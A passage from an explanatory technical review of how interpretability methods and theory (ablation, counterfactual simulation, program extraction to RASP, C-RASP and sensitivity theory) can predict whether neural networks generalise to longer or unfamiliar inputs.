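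On the unfamiliar strings, networks with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation, as expected. Networks with sign-matching heads followed it better, even though those heads were just as strongly associated with the rule. All the unfamiliar strings end with equal totals, so a sign-matching head attends to everything except the violations, which may be why it makes the network follow the rule less well. Flattening one head at a time, or replacing each attention pattern with its average, gave the same result.

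However, the researchers classified the heads for this comparison by how they behaved on the unfamiliar strings, which a tester would not have before deployment. When they classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, the ablation tended to lower accuracy for both kinds. A quarter of the heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the unfamiliar ones.

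Ablating heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often substantially changed how the networks classified unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. An ablation that does no harm at training size therefore does not show that a component is unimportant. The networks may have backup mechanisms that compensate for a lost head on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing on either kind of sentence, so those heads neither helped nor hindered the models.

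Ablation on familiar inputs can be much more informative than this, as it was for Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks. The result still needed interpreting, because the type of network that generalized better at sorting did worse at finding a minimum.

### Prediction or explanation

These results bear on a disagreement about what it means to understand a network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that someone understands a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call prediction the strongest form of evaluation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar standard to language models' explanations of their own answers,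 under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related questions.

Li and colleagues go further and do not require a predictive feature to cause the behaviour it predicts. They compare their approach to genetics, where a correlation can link red hair to painkiller tolerance before anyone knows the mechanism. On this view, violation tracking is a trace left by the rule and can be useful for prediction whether or not the network uses it to carry out the rule.

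A correlation alone doesn't show when it will stop holding. A network with a hierarchical head probably follows the nesting rule, but the head doesn't show which strings the network will get wrong. The causal account of the sorting networks was specific enough to correctly predict failures on closely spaced numbers, even in short lists. Program extraction attempts to produce a complete causal account, in the form of a program that anyone could run on any input.

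But causal accounts can fail on new kinds of input, just as the networks they describe can, because researchers usually build them from familiar data. Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and a neuron that makes a translation model choose masculine words. The neuron might represent "doctor" or "male". Switching it on and off confirms that it has an effect, but no experiment on such data can show which concept it represents. They also cite a real case, in which a feature that controlled refusals in chat-style text could not be carried over to ordinary web text.

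The two approaches suit different purposes. A tester choosing among 20 networks trained from different seeds needs only a reliable ranking, which a correlation can supply. Deciding how large an input is safe for a particular network requires knowing what breaks and at what input size. Lee and colleagues themselves judge that none of four common families of methods is fully falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they rate attention patterns lowest. The bracket results suggest that this rating is too harsh, at least where many networks are available for comparison.

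### Following a known mechanism to new inputs

The best evidence for the causal side comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). They asked which of a single model's answers are right, rather than which of many networks will generalize. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters.

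They began with tasks for which earlier research had proposed a causal mechanism. In one, the model must say whether a price lies between two bounds. The proposed mechanism checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, then combines the two results. To find where the model stores one of these results, the researchers ran pairs of prompts and copied part of the internal state from one run into the other. A training procedure adjusted which part they copied until the answer changed as it would if the model used the proposed mechanism.

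Their main method, counterfactual simulation, then handles a new prompt in three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of its state that holds the intermediate result.
2. Copy that part into several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Check how often the outputs are what the mechanism predicts. If they usually are, the model has probably used its normal mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer is probably right.

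The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a simple classifier to predict the intermediate result from the same part of the state, and treats low confidence as a sign of error. Neither method needs examples of the model's mistakes, which helps in detecting shortcuts because a network with a perfect in-distribution score has no in-distribution mistakes to learn from.

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks: working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the price question, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction. They changed each task in two ways, for instance by adding typos or switching language. The table gives AUROC scores, here the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, for counterfactual simulation, the model's own confidence, and an ordinary classifier. The classifier was trained to tell right answers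 from wrong ones using the model's state at the end of the prompt. Where a method has several versions, the score is for the best one.

| Task | Model's confidence | Ordinary classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, as usual | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Names, different language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, as usual | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
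| Multiple choice, as usual | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Knowing the mechanism did not consistently help on familiar prompts. When the prompts changed, counterfactual simulation was best in eight of ten cases and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The ordinary classifier was the best of the three methods on familiar prices, but it lost most of its predictive value when only the currency format changed. Value probing was only occasionally competitive.

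However, some parts of the early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later. The advantage was also smallest for multiple-choice questions, which cover subjects that have little in common except the format, so less of the mechanism is known.

A more serious difficulty for larger inputs is that both methods look for an intermediate result the model has failed to form properly, so they can miss one that is clear but wrong. For example, the carry-dropping network from the first section might form a clear "no carry" in a column that should have sent one. Value probing would then report high confidence. Counterfactual simulation would also find nothing unusual if it used the network's own answer as its reference, because a clear "no carry" has the same effect in any sum. Most of the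 changes Huang and colleagues made leave the amount of computation the same. One added length to the instruction-following task, but the model's accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%.

### Attention on longer inputs

*Attend or Perish* (2025) studies the effect of input length directly. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on six tasks with known step-by-step solutions. For each token of a solution, the researchers marked the earlier tokens needed to get it right. They combined the attention of all layers into a single map and measured the share that fell on the needed tokens. In the flip-flop task below, the model follows commands that write to, flip and read two one-bit memories. In the translation task, it converts a string symbol by symbol using a table given in the prompt.

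| Task | Accuracy at training sizes | Accuracy on longer inputs | Attention on needed tokens, training sizes | Attention on needed tokens, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | 100% | 99.2% | 19% | 15% |
| Translation | 100% | 0% | 17% | 4% |
| Reversing a string | 96% | 54% | 8% | 4% |
| Addition | 97% | 1.6% | 14% | 8% |

The addition model trained on numbers of one to four digits, and the longer sums had five to ten. *Attend or Perish* describes the models as following a seemingly correct algorithm at training sizes. The attention maps gave little warning of what came next. Flip-flop and translation looked much alike at training sizes, yet one held up on longer inputs and the other collapsed completely. (The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ in how many tokens they need.)

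Attention to the needed tokens fell on longer inputs, but a tester can see this only by running those inputs, which also reveals the wrong answers. Low attention also doesn't always accompany errors. In string reversal, attention to the needed tokens was about half as high for wrong answers as for right ones. In the flip-flop task, it was about twice as high for the few wrong answers. The paper acknowledges that attention to irrelevant tokens may do no harm and that the combined map leaves out the feed-forward networks. A complete lack of attention to the needed tokens is stronger evidence, because a model that doesn't attend to them at all cannot be running the right algorithm.

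A network's internals at training size sometimes hint at how it will fail on larger inputs. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examined attention in a model that had to copy strings. Ideally, each output position would attend to the matching input position, forming a clean diagonal on the attention map, but the diagonal was untidy even within the training length. The model tracked its position partly by attending to markers at the boundary between input and output, and this pattern broke down once the copied position passed the training length. Other attention heads tracked position by matching nearby text, which fails when the same passage occurs twice. A tester could check for this second weakness with repeated passages, without using longer strings.

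Another approach is to check whether a network works the same way internally under different conditions. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, 2026) extracted circuits, the small sets of connections that drive each decision, from image classifiers. Their score is high when the circuit for a class such as "dog" stays similar across image styles and differs from the circuits for other classes. Across 48 classifiers, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older similarity measures.

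The paper also proves that the score recovers the true ranking of classifiers as the number of sampled styles grows. But the proof assumes that more accurate classifiers have better scores, which is the main thing a sceptic would question, so the support for that assumption comes from the experiments. Banerjee and colleagues tested only changes of image style, but a similar check for size could compare a network's circuits at several sizes within the training range. If a circuit kept changing from 4 items to 8 to 16, that would be a reason to doubt that it would stay the same at 32.

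### A competition to spot fragile answers

A 2026 competition applied methods like these to much larger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) asks entrants to judge whether a model's correct answer to a difficult maths problem is robust. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which AI systems solve such problems. The entrant's program receives the problem, the model and a type of change, such as rewording, renaming variables, typos or irrelevant information. It must predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions. Some changes remove a necessary premise, so the model should recognise that the problem has no solution. None of the listed types of change makes the problem larger.

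The organizers show that rewording a problem or adding typos can lower even strong models' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 100% to 60% on one reworded problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on another with added typos. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such falls are.

Before the competition, the organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model. A classifier that read the model's internal state at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing, since its results varied by about 8 percentage points. A classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, and its results varied by about 10 points. Entries closed on 25 October, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* site, and the organizers plan to present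 the final results at a workshop on 11 December 2026.

The hidden test combines 30 problems with at least eight models, giving about 240 cases. If these were independent, chance could move an entry's score by about 6 percentage points either way. But they may be far from independent, because *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which describes an entry to the competition, finds that robustness seems to depend on the problem rather than the particular model. In the extreme case, where all the models fail on the same problems, the test has only 30 independent cases and the margin grows to about 18 points.

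That entry uses a model's internal state as the model processes a problem to estimate how long a reference model would need to reason about it. It treats long reasoning as a sign of difficulty and predicts robustness from difficulty alone, without training on examples of robust or fragile answers. The paper attributes the gain to the internal state. An entry can therefore do well by recognizing hard problems, without identifying any shortcut the model uses to solve them.

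## Can the learned procedure be extracted as a readable program?

A network's attention patterns can hint that it will fail on larger inputs, but they don't show which wrong answers it will produce. If someone could rewrite a trained network as a few lines of code, they could run the code on an input of any size, or read it and work out what would break it.

Research on networks' internals usually produces circuits, whose connections often link particular positions. When a network copies a list, the next item could come from anywhere in the input, so a circuit for ten-item lists would contain separate connections to all ten positions and none to an eleventh. A program would replace these connections with one rule, such as "find the item just written and output the one that follows it in the input". The rule predicts the network's output for lists of any length, so a test at any length could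 prove it wrong.

### Automata from recurrent networks

The earliest extracted programs were finite automata, the machines with a fixed set of states described earlier. They suit recurrent networks, which also read one symbol at a time. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, built an automaton by repeatedly querying the network:

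1. An algorithm called L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, runs the network on strings of its choosing and records which ones the network accepts. It then proposes the smallest automaton that fits the record.
2. The method also builds a cruder automaton by dividing the network's possible memory states into regions and treating each region as a single state.
3. If the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it. A string that L*'s automaton got wrong goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the method divides one of the regions more finely.
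4. The loop ends when the two automata agree or time runs out.

On networks trained on small random languages, the extracted automata typically matched the network on about 99.9% of random strings of 1,000 symbols. However, agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network on every string.

The counterexamples were at least as useful as the automata. One network learned to recognize balanced brackets mixed with letters and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. L* produced automata that handled nesting one level deeper each time, until the search found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network learned to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling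 found no such error in 400 seconds.

Extraction failed for the email network. The last automaton that L* proposed had 134 states and predicted the network's answers on the training strings hardly better than chance. Weiss and colleagues report that when a network had not learned the intended rule, the search typically found several errors early, then built ever larger automata until time ran out. A failed extraction was therefore a warning sign. The errors they print are short strings, though, so they reveal defects that a test had missed rather than ones that appear only on longer strings.

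Transformers have no running memory to divide into regions. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) works around this by approximating a transformer as a machine with continuous states, then applying L*. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror what attention heads and feed-forward networks do. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained modified transformers that convert directly into code. Neither of the last two approaches showed whether an unmodified, ordinarily trained transformer contains a short program.

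### Sixteen million lines cut to three

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small GPT-2-style transformers with one to four layers. Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program, then removes the unnecessary parts.

The rewriting creates a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network. The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. In a layer with four heads, each variable can pass through any of the heads or bypass them all, so one variable becomes five. Each of the five can then pass through the feed-forward network or bypass it, which makes ten. Four layers therefore turn 2 variables into 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. Most lines of the program describe attention, because a head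 can compare any variable with any other. In the fourth layer, 2,000 × 2,000 comparisons in each of four heads account for 16 million lines.

These variables are easier to read than the network's own numbers because each entry usually stands for a particular token or position. Layer normalization rescales the list of numbers at each position by an amount that depends on the list. The rewriting is exact only if the method can replace this operation with a fixed rescaling without changing the network's answers.

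Causal pruning then gives each connection a trainable switch. Training rewards the program for reproducing the network's outputs and penalizes it for every connection it keeps. The method removes whole connections between components before it examines individual variables, which avoids writing out 16 million lines. Raising the penalty produces shorter programs that match the network less closely.

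Finally, the method tries to replace each remaining table of numbers with a simple primitive, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position". This worked for 34% of the tables that direct attention, 30% of those that produce the output and 19% of the feed-forward operations. The researchers had to interpret the rest by inspecting them.

An extraction counts as successful if some program gives exactly the same output as the network on at least 90% of random inputs. The researchers then keep the shortest such program. (The criterion applies before the switch to primitives. Two of the programs they print match their networks only 80% and 86% of the time after it.)

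The largest reduction came from a task in which the network must name the most frequent letter in a string. A four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines, and a one-layer network became one of 56. Pruning cut both to equivalent three-line programs that calculate each letter's share of the string and output the letter with the largest share.

### Reading the code for copying and brackets

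A two-layer network learned to copy lists in which no number occurs twice. Its extracted program works as follows:

1. At each position, store the token one place to the left.
2. Find the position in the input where the stored token equals the token just written.
3. Output the token at that position.
4. If there is nothing to output, write the end marker.

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23. The program finds the position that stores 23 as the preceding number. That position holds 6, so the program outputs 6. A special case for the separator makes the program start with 14. This is the induction head described earlier, and the method recovered it automatically.

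The code also shows which kinds of lists the network would probably fail on, even when they are short. If 23 occurred twice, followed by 6 in one place and 9 in the other, the program would find both positions and blend them. When the training lists could repeat single numbers but not pairs of neighbouring numbers, the extracted programs matched the last two numbers instead of only the last one.

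Other networks read strings of brackets nested up to a fixed number of levels deep and had to list the symbols that could come next. For a limit of four levels, the program calculates the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the string. The start marker occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of a single bracket. The program allows another opening bracket if the opening share exceeds the closing share by less than four times the marker's share, which means that fewer than four brackets are still open. This rule is correct at any length, but the differences between shares shrink as the string grows and will eventually require more precision than the network has.

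The program for brackets nested at most two levels deep gives opening and closing brackets unequal weights and corrects for this later. It was right on all the test strings, which had up to 150 symbols. But Huang, Bakalova and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such an imbalance may cause errors on very long strings. Reading the program therefore gives a tester a reason to try longer strings.

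### Extraction as a warning system

The researchers expected extraction to work only on networks that generalize to longer inputs, because of a conjecture that transformers generalize on tasks that short RASP programs can solve. They trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and counted a network as generalizing if it got at least 90% of inputs right at lengths of 101 to 150. For each of 28 tasks, they kept the network that generalized best. Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting and copying, and 17 were formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule.

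| Tasks | Generalized, program extracted | Generalized, no program | Failed, program extracted | Failed, no program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Formal languages | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 17 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Extraction produced a program for 17 of the 28 networks, and all 17 generalized, so a successful extraction was a good sign. Of the 11 without a program, six failed on longer inputs and five were false alarms. A failed extraction was therefore only weak evidence of a shortcut, though the 55% failure rate in this group was still higher than the 21% rate across all 28 networks.

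If extraction were unrelated to generalization, all six failing networks would end up in the group without programs only about once in 800 times. But only 17 networks yielded a program, and even if the networks were independent, a sample that small is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16% among such networks. Choosing the best network for each task also leaves out the most interesting comparison, between good and bad networks trained on the same task.

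Huang, Bakalova and colleagues tried extraction on a larger set of 31 networks trained on the algorithmic tasks, and it succeeded on exactly the 13 that generalized. However, 11 of the 31 were snapshots from two training runs, and some of those snapshots still made many errors at the training length.

They also trained networks from ten random seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had shown generalization. Of these 80 networks, 56 yielded a program and 56 generalized, but not the same 56. In a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks yielded programs although none of the ten generalized. For copying in reverse, nine yielded programs and eight generalized. Extraction would therefore have wrongly suggested that at least three networks generalized. The number could be higher because the paper gives only totals for each task.

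Extraction failed on 11 of the 28 tasks, each time because of layer normalization. No pruned version with a fixed rescaling matched the network closely enough. The warning therefore came from one component's behaviour and didn't require anyone to read a program. This may explain some of the false alarms. For example, extraction worked for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep but failed for three, although the three-level network was perfect at every length tested. A limit of three seems unlikely to require a fundamentally different algorithm.

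One of the five false alarms may have been correct. In that task, the network has to determine whether the last symbol other than 2 was a 0. Earlier research found that transformers struggle to do this perfectly, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design especially difficult test strings. A long run of 2s would require the network to look far back, but such runs are probably rare in random strings.

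### Programs fitted to the longer inputs

The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens but fitted the programs to the networks' behaviour on inputs of up to 150. The results in the table are therefore not predictions made from training-size data alone. A tester who can run the network at length 150 can check its answers directly. The link between extraction and generalization may also be partly circular, because a network that fails on long inputs may behave too erratically for any short program to match it.

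The researchers tested this with six networks that scored at least 99.4% at the training length but failed at lengths of 101 to 150. When they fitted and checked programs only at lengths of up to 50, extraction succeeded for three of the six, so a tester limited to training-size inputs would have wrongly approved those three. The programs also didn't help explain the failures, because they stopped matching the networks on longer inputs, where layer normalization began to matter. Extraction failed for the other three networks even at lengths of up to 50, so at least some networks show signs of the problem at the training size.

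Matching 90% of outputs is also a loose standard for finding rare errors. The hypothetical carry-dropping network from the first section agrees with correct addition on about 96% of random sums, even at 1,000 digits. A correct addition program would therefore meet the 90% standard as a description of the defective network, and anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the network adds correctly at every length.

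The program also differs from the network in its primitives. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues multiply their tables by 10,000, which makes attention so sharp that dispersion would not affect the program on any realistic input, though it may still affect the network. Running the program can therefore predict errors in the learned procedure, but not errors caused by dispersion.

The method also depends on how the network represents position. If a table has one row for each position up to 150, the program has no instructions for position 151. Replacing the table with a rule such as "attend to the previous position" covers later positions, but assumes that the network would continue the pattern.

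### Code that counts to seven and answers six

Another approach is to train a network that already has the form of a program, so no approximate matching is needed. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested the modified transformers of Friedman and colleagues on nine tasks. One task was to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurred. The extracted program made no errors on its test sample, but a formal verifier, which searches systematically for errors, found a wrong answer for a list of seven 4s.

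The code showed that the program had correctly counted seven 4s but could only give answers that appeared in the training data, which ranged from 1 to 6, so it answered 6. A reader can predict from these possible answers alone that the program will fail on any list in which an item occurs more than six times, regardless of the list's length.

The researchers then ran a similar network on all 335,922 lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols. It failed on 42, all of which contained an item that occurred six or seven times. A test of 1,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from that set would miss all 42 about 88% of the time. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, networks from all five seeds were correct on every list.

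Other programs were much harder to understand. Ranking items by frequency produced programs of more than 2,000 lines. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could trace individual errors through them, such as a correct count that pushed the final score towards the wrong answer, but they could not recover the whole algorithm. Proofs of correctness were also limited to small inputs. For one task, the verifier took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens and did not finish within eight hours on inputs of eight, so the researchers had to run the program on every eight-token input instead.

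Forcing a network into the form of a program can also reduce its accuracy. During training, these networks can blend several options, but the final code must use just one. Partway through training on addition, one network got 90.5% of sums right, but the program extracted from it then got 14.2%. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) restricts the network further to get shorter programs. Each attention head fetches one number, and each small feed-forward unit combines about two, so that an automatic search can find the unit's formula. Neither design can show what an ordinary network has learned.

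### Attention heads in language models

The method of Huang, Bakalova and colleagues does not apply directly to language models because it assumes a fixed encoding for each position, while most current models use rotary encoding. The researchers also think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks, and induction heads are some evidence of this.

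In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) extracted code from larger models one attention head at a time. They showed the language model Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where a head attends and asked it to write Python code that reproduces the pattern from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs for about $150, one for each head in four models with up to three billion parameters. They scored each program by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the head's. With the best available program for each head, the overlap averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B.

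The researchers also replaced a quarter of the heads with the programs, which increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But they started with the heads the programs matched best, and many of those attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, switching such heads off did no more damage than replacing them with code.

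These programs describe where a head attends, but the model's weights still determine how the information is used. The programs therefore cannot be run in place of the model to predict its answers on a longer input. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether the programs still match the heads as texts grow longer, which would be a natural first check.

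## Can theory say in advance which tasks will generalise to larger inputs?

Testing a network from the outside, studying its internals and extracting a program from it all require a trained network. With a theory that needed only a description of the task, a developer could predict failure on larger inputs before training. Zhou and colleagues proposed a conjecture of this kind in 2023, and the extraction experiments in the previous section relied on it.

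### Short programs that work at every length

The conjecture uses the programming language RASP from the previous section. A RASP program has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each line either applies a function to every position separately or gathers values from earlier positions that meet a condition, as an attention head does.

Some RASP programs describe computations that a transformer could perform in theory but would struggle to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore defined a restricted version, RASP-L. Its programs can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but they cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Learning to halve positions up to 20 would not ensure that a network halved position 50 correctly.

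According to the conjecture, a transformer that has trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. The rule is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and fails elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data, so a network will tend to learn a shortcut if the shortcut's program is shorter than the algorithm's. They offer this as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the trained weights resemble a compiled program.

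One of their tasks was counting from one number to another, such as from 2 to 5. A program can look up the two numbers, start at the first, and keep adding 1 to the last number written until it reaches the second. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly up to the longest length tested, 150. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalize at all, perhaps because a program could then stop after a fixed number of tokens.

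Finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a list without repeats also have short RASP-L programs, and networks generalized on all three. Zhou and colleagues could not write short programs for addition, parity, or copying strings with many repeats, and networks failed to generalize on these tasks. For addition and parity, the networks did no better than chance when inputs were five or more tokens longer than those in training.

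Researchers already knew that transformers struggle with addition and parity, so explaining those failures is weak evidence for the conjecture. A better test is to change a task's format so that its RASP-L program becomes shorter or longer. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled each position and had the network write down the label of each 1, followed by the parity so far. Each step then depends only on the previous one, so a short program exists. Most networks trained on more than 35 symbols could then handle 50. For the most-frequent-symbol task, they asked for written working that no short RASP-L program can produce, and accuracy fell.

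*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) extends the idea to tasks that can be solved by repeating a RASP-L program, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Copying, parity and addition all have such solutions, and looped transformers generalised better than the baselines on tasks of this kind.

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that no RASP-L program solves a given task. A prediction that a task will fail to generalise may therefore mean only that nobody has found such a program.

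### A program that only counts

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaces RASP-L with a precisely defined language, C-RASP. At each position, a C-RASP program keeps true-or-false statements and whole-number counts. It can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a statement. It can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine statements with "and" and "not". An extended version allows local tests, such as what the previous symbol was, and periodic tests, such as whether a position is even.

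The following program accepts properly nested brackets up to a depth of D:

1. *opens* = the number of opening brackets so far
2. *closes* = the number of closing brackets so far
3. *bad* = true if *closes* exceeds *opens*, or if *opens* − *closes* exceeds D
4. *errors* = the number of positions so far at which *bad* is true
5. At the end, accept if *errors* is 0 and *opens* equals *closes*

On the string "())(" with D = 2, it runs like this:

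| Position | Symbol | *opens* | *closes* | *bad* | *errors* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, so the shortcut that compares only totals would accept this string, but the program rejects it because *errors* is 1. The same five lines work for any number of brackets.

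A transformer can carry out lines 1 and 2 with attention heads that give every position equal weight. Line 4 needs a second layer of attention, because it counts the results of line 3.

### Why counting cannot compute parity

The proof that parity has no C-RASP program starts with the simpler task of deciding whether a string made up only of a's has even length. Suppose the program has no position tests. The count of a's rises by one at each position, and the count of any other symbol stays at zero. Comparing sums of these counts amounts to comparing a linear function of the position with a constant, so the result stops changing beyond some point. After that, a count of the positions where the result is "true" either rises by one each time or stops rising, and the same argument applies to comparisons built on it. Such a program therefore gives the same answer for all sufficiently long strings,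 so it can't test for even length, which requires the answer to change each time an a is added.

A periodic test solves the simpler even-length task, because the program can check whether the last position is even. It doesn't solve parity, because the 1s can be anywhere in the string. The proof puts blocks of 0s around each 1, with lengths chosen so that every 1 falls at the same point in every cycle and the 1s are too far apart for a local test to cover two of them. Position tests then don't help, so the program can't solve parity, just as it couldn't solve the even-length task without them.

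### A learner that picks the simplest fit

A C-RASP program shows that a rule exists, but connecting this to learning requires a separate theorem. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* defines an idealized learner that receives longer and longer training inputs. At stage n, the learner is given the right answers to all inputs up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit those answers and accept inputs up to length n, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity score includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalizes attention scores that depend on position alone, which discourages accidental links between distant positions.

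The theorem uses a *limit transformer*, a mathematical construct that accepts inputs of any length and represents a series of transformers with ever longer inputs. If the limit transformer can do the task and uses position only in local and periodic ways, then for every n above some threshold, the transformer the learner picks for length n is correct on all inputs up to that length. Every program in the extended version of C-RASP converts into such a limit transformer, so the guarantee covers every task that one of these programs can solve.

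As the first section showed, however long the training inputs are, some rule that stops passing carries after a certain number of columns will still fit them. But if the correct rule has a fixed complexity, the learner never needs to pick one much more complex, and only finitely many rules are that simple. Each wrong rule among them gives a wrong answer at some input length. Once the training inputs exceed the longest of those lengths, which the theorem doesn't give, only correct rules remain.

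Copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers fall outside the guarantee. If an input is cut in half, a limit transformer of the required kind can carry information from the first half to the second only through a fixed number of totals, each summed over a group of positions. A total over N positions holds roughly log N bits, or about 20 bits (using log base 2) for a million positions. Copying an arbitrary N-bit string requires all N bits, so any fixed number of totals is too few once the string is long enough. Addition is at least as hard, because adding zero to a number means copying it.

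The paper also checked these predictions on transformers trained in the ordinary way, using lengths up to 50 for training and 101 to 150 for testing. The transformers succeeded and failed as predicted on eight algorithmic tasks. Of 17 formal languages that a finite automaton can recognize, they generalized on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably have none.

In one of those four, the network must decide whether the last symbol other than "e" was a "b". An automaton needs only two states for this. But counts don't record which symbol came last, and a local test cannot see past a long enough run of e's. (A network in the extraction study passed on this task, but only on random strings.)

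Older classifications of difficulty miss these differences. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that a transformer can copy all strings of any fixed length, even though networks rarely learn to copy at longer lengths. All the tasks in the paper belong to the circuit class TC⁰, so membership in that class cannot distinguish the tasks that generalise from those that don't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the other known classes. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP highly predictive in experiments and uses an extension, C*-RASP, with a similar guarantee.

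The guarantees still depend on the idealised learner. Real training adjusts weights step by step using a sample of inputs, and it is not guaranteed to find the simplest network that fits.

### Functions that change with every symbol

Hahn and Rofin's sensitivity theory (2024) deals directly with learning. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares it with C-RASP and five other theories. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all n-bit strings.

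Parity of n bits has the highest possible sensitivity, n. In a majority vote, flipping a bit changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied, so the average sensitivity is lower. It is about 8 for 100 bits and grows like √n. For the question "are all the bits 1?", the average sensitivity is almost zero, because flipping one bit of a random string almost never changes the answer.

Hahn and Rofin showed that if a function is sensitive to its input, a transformer that computes it is also sensitive to small changes in its weights. The solutions are therefore sharp, isolated minima of the loss, which are hard for gradient descent to find. The theory predicts that a task is hard to learn if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n. The theory covers only yes-or-no functions of random bits, and low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the task.

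### Seven theories and 135 networks per task

Altabaa and colleagues applied the seven theories to 19 tasks and proved new results where a theory did not yet make a prediction. To measure length generalization, they trained transformers on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested them at sizes up to 256. They used three network sizes, nine positional encoding options (two of which had no positional encoding) and five seeds, for a total of 135 networks per task. For most tasks, they rescaled accuracy so that always giving the best constant answer scored 0%. They counted a task as easy if any network scored at least 90% at every size tested.

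This comparison excludes three tasks that involve looking up a symbol by its position, because the networks trained on a modified version of them. Of the other 16, six turned out easy and ten hard. The table breaks down the predictions that Altabaa and colleagues list. Sensitivity applies to only six of the tasks.

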